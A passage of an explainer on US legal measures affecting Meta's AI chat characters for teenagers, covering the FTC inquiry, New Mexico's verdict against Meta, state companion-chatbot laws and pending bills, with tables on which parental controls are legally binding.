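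The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including Meta, to explain how they test chatbots for harm to children, approve characters, make money from engagement and inform parents about risks. The FTC used a power meant for studying an industry, so the order doesn't require the companies to change their products.

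If Meta told the FTC during the inquiry how often its characters broke their rules, the agency could still publish the findings in a general report or use them to open an enforcement case. Parents would benefit most from figures that Meta hasn't disclosed itself.

### What New Mexico won

In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act and ordered it to pay $375 million in penalties. The jury considered what Meta had told young people about its platforms, not which parental controls it should build. To count the violations, jurors had to decide how many people under 18 had used a platform because Meta hadn't properly informed them of the alleged risks, or would have stayed away if it had. The final judgment includes that instruction (New Mexico Courts, 2026).

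A judge heard the second phase, which covered whether Meta had created a public nuisance and what it should do about it. EPIC put the resulting August judgment at nearly $1 billion. Fortune reported that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, considered the multistate settlement weaker than what his state had won.

The verdict required no off switch, topic limits or reports. The judge could order changes to Meta's products in the second phase, but EPIC's summary, which mentions the size of the judgment, lists no duties concerning AI characters. Any protection specific to New Mexico families would therefore come from the judge's order, not from the verdict or the multistate settlement.

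The table compares the measures by what they would give a parent.

| Measure | Off switch for AI characters | Topic limits | Reports to parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multistate consent judgment | Not among the terms California listed | Not among the terms California listed | None on AI chats among the terms California listed |
| Texas agreement | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| California's SB 243 | No | Only limits on some sexual content and on suicide and self-harm | No |
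| New York's AI companion law | No | No, but requires crisis referrals | No |
| GUARD Act (bill) | Would ban AI companions for minors | Unnecessary for banned companions | No |
| CHAT Act (bill) | Would require a parent's consent first | Would block sexually explicit companions | Would require alerts about suicidal thoughts |
| FTC inquiry | No | No | No |
| New Mexico jury verdict | No | No | No |

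### When a voluntary promise has legal force

Federal law and state consumer protection laws prohibit Meta from making deceptive claims about its controls, even about controls that are voluntary. The New Mexico verdict shows that a deception case against Meta can succeed. The consent judgment also bars the company from making false, misleading or deceptive statements about its safety features, though the judgment's definitions may make this ban harder to apply to AI chats.

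A claim about a working product is easier to challenge than a claim about a plan. Suppose Meta brings the characters back and tells parents that the characters discuss only school, sports and hobbies. If testers then find that one conversation in 20 turns romantic, a state could argue that Meta misled parents. Careful tests would be useful evidence, particularly if Meta's own tests had shown the same problem.

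The October promise of an off switch is different because Mosseri and Wang described it as a plan, and a delay doesn't prove that Meta was lying when it announced the plan. A state would have a stronger case if internal messages showed that Meta didn't intend to build the switch, or if the company told parents it was available when it wasn't.

Even a successful case might not give parents the off switch. Meta could correct a misleading claim by changing the wording, and a court could impose a penalty without ordering the company to build anything. A law requiring the off switch would be much more direct.

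The table below covers the promises Meta made in October 2025 and the protections it said it already had. It lists a measure as legally binding only if the multistate judgment, the Texas agreement or one of the two state laws above requires it. New Mexico's order may impose separate duties there.

| Promise or protection in October 2025 | Legally binding? | On whom and where |
|---|---|---|
| Parents can turn off one-on-one chats with AI characters | No | Meta's choice |
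| Parents can block specific characters | No | Meta's choice |
| Parents can see topics discussed with characters | No | Meta's choice |
| Parents can see topics discussed with Meta AI | No | Meta's choice, although it has delivered this control |
| Teenagers can use only a limited group of characters, on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies | No | Meta's choice; California restricts some sexual content but doesn't limit characters to particular subjects |
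| Parents can see whether a teenager is chatting with characters | No | Meta's choice |
| Parents can limit time on the app to as little as 15 minutes a day | Partly | Meta must set a two-hour default on Facebook and Instagram in 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and under a separate agreement in Texas; the 15-minute option isn't among the terms California listed |
| AIs avoid age-inappropriate talk about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders | Partly | Companies offering companion chatbots in California and New York must have procedures for suicide and self-harm; neither law has a similar rule for eating disorders |
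| AI replies to teenagers follow the 13+ standard | Unclear | Meta must maintain existing content protections for teenagers under the multistate judgment, but the exclusion for messages may leave out AI chats |
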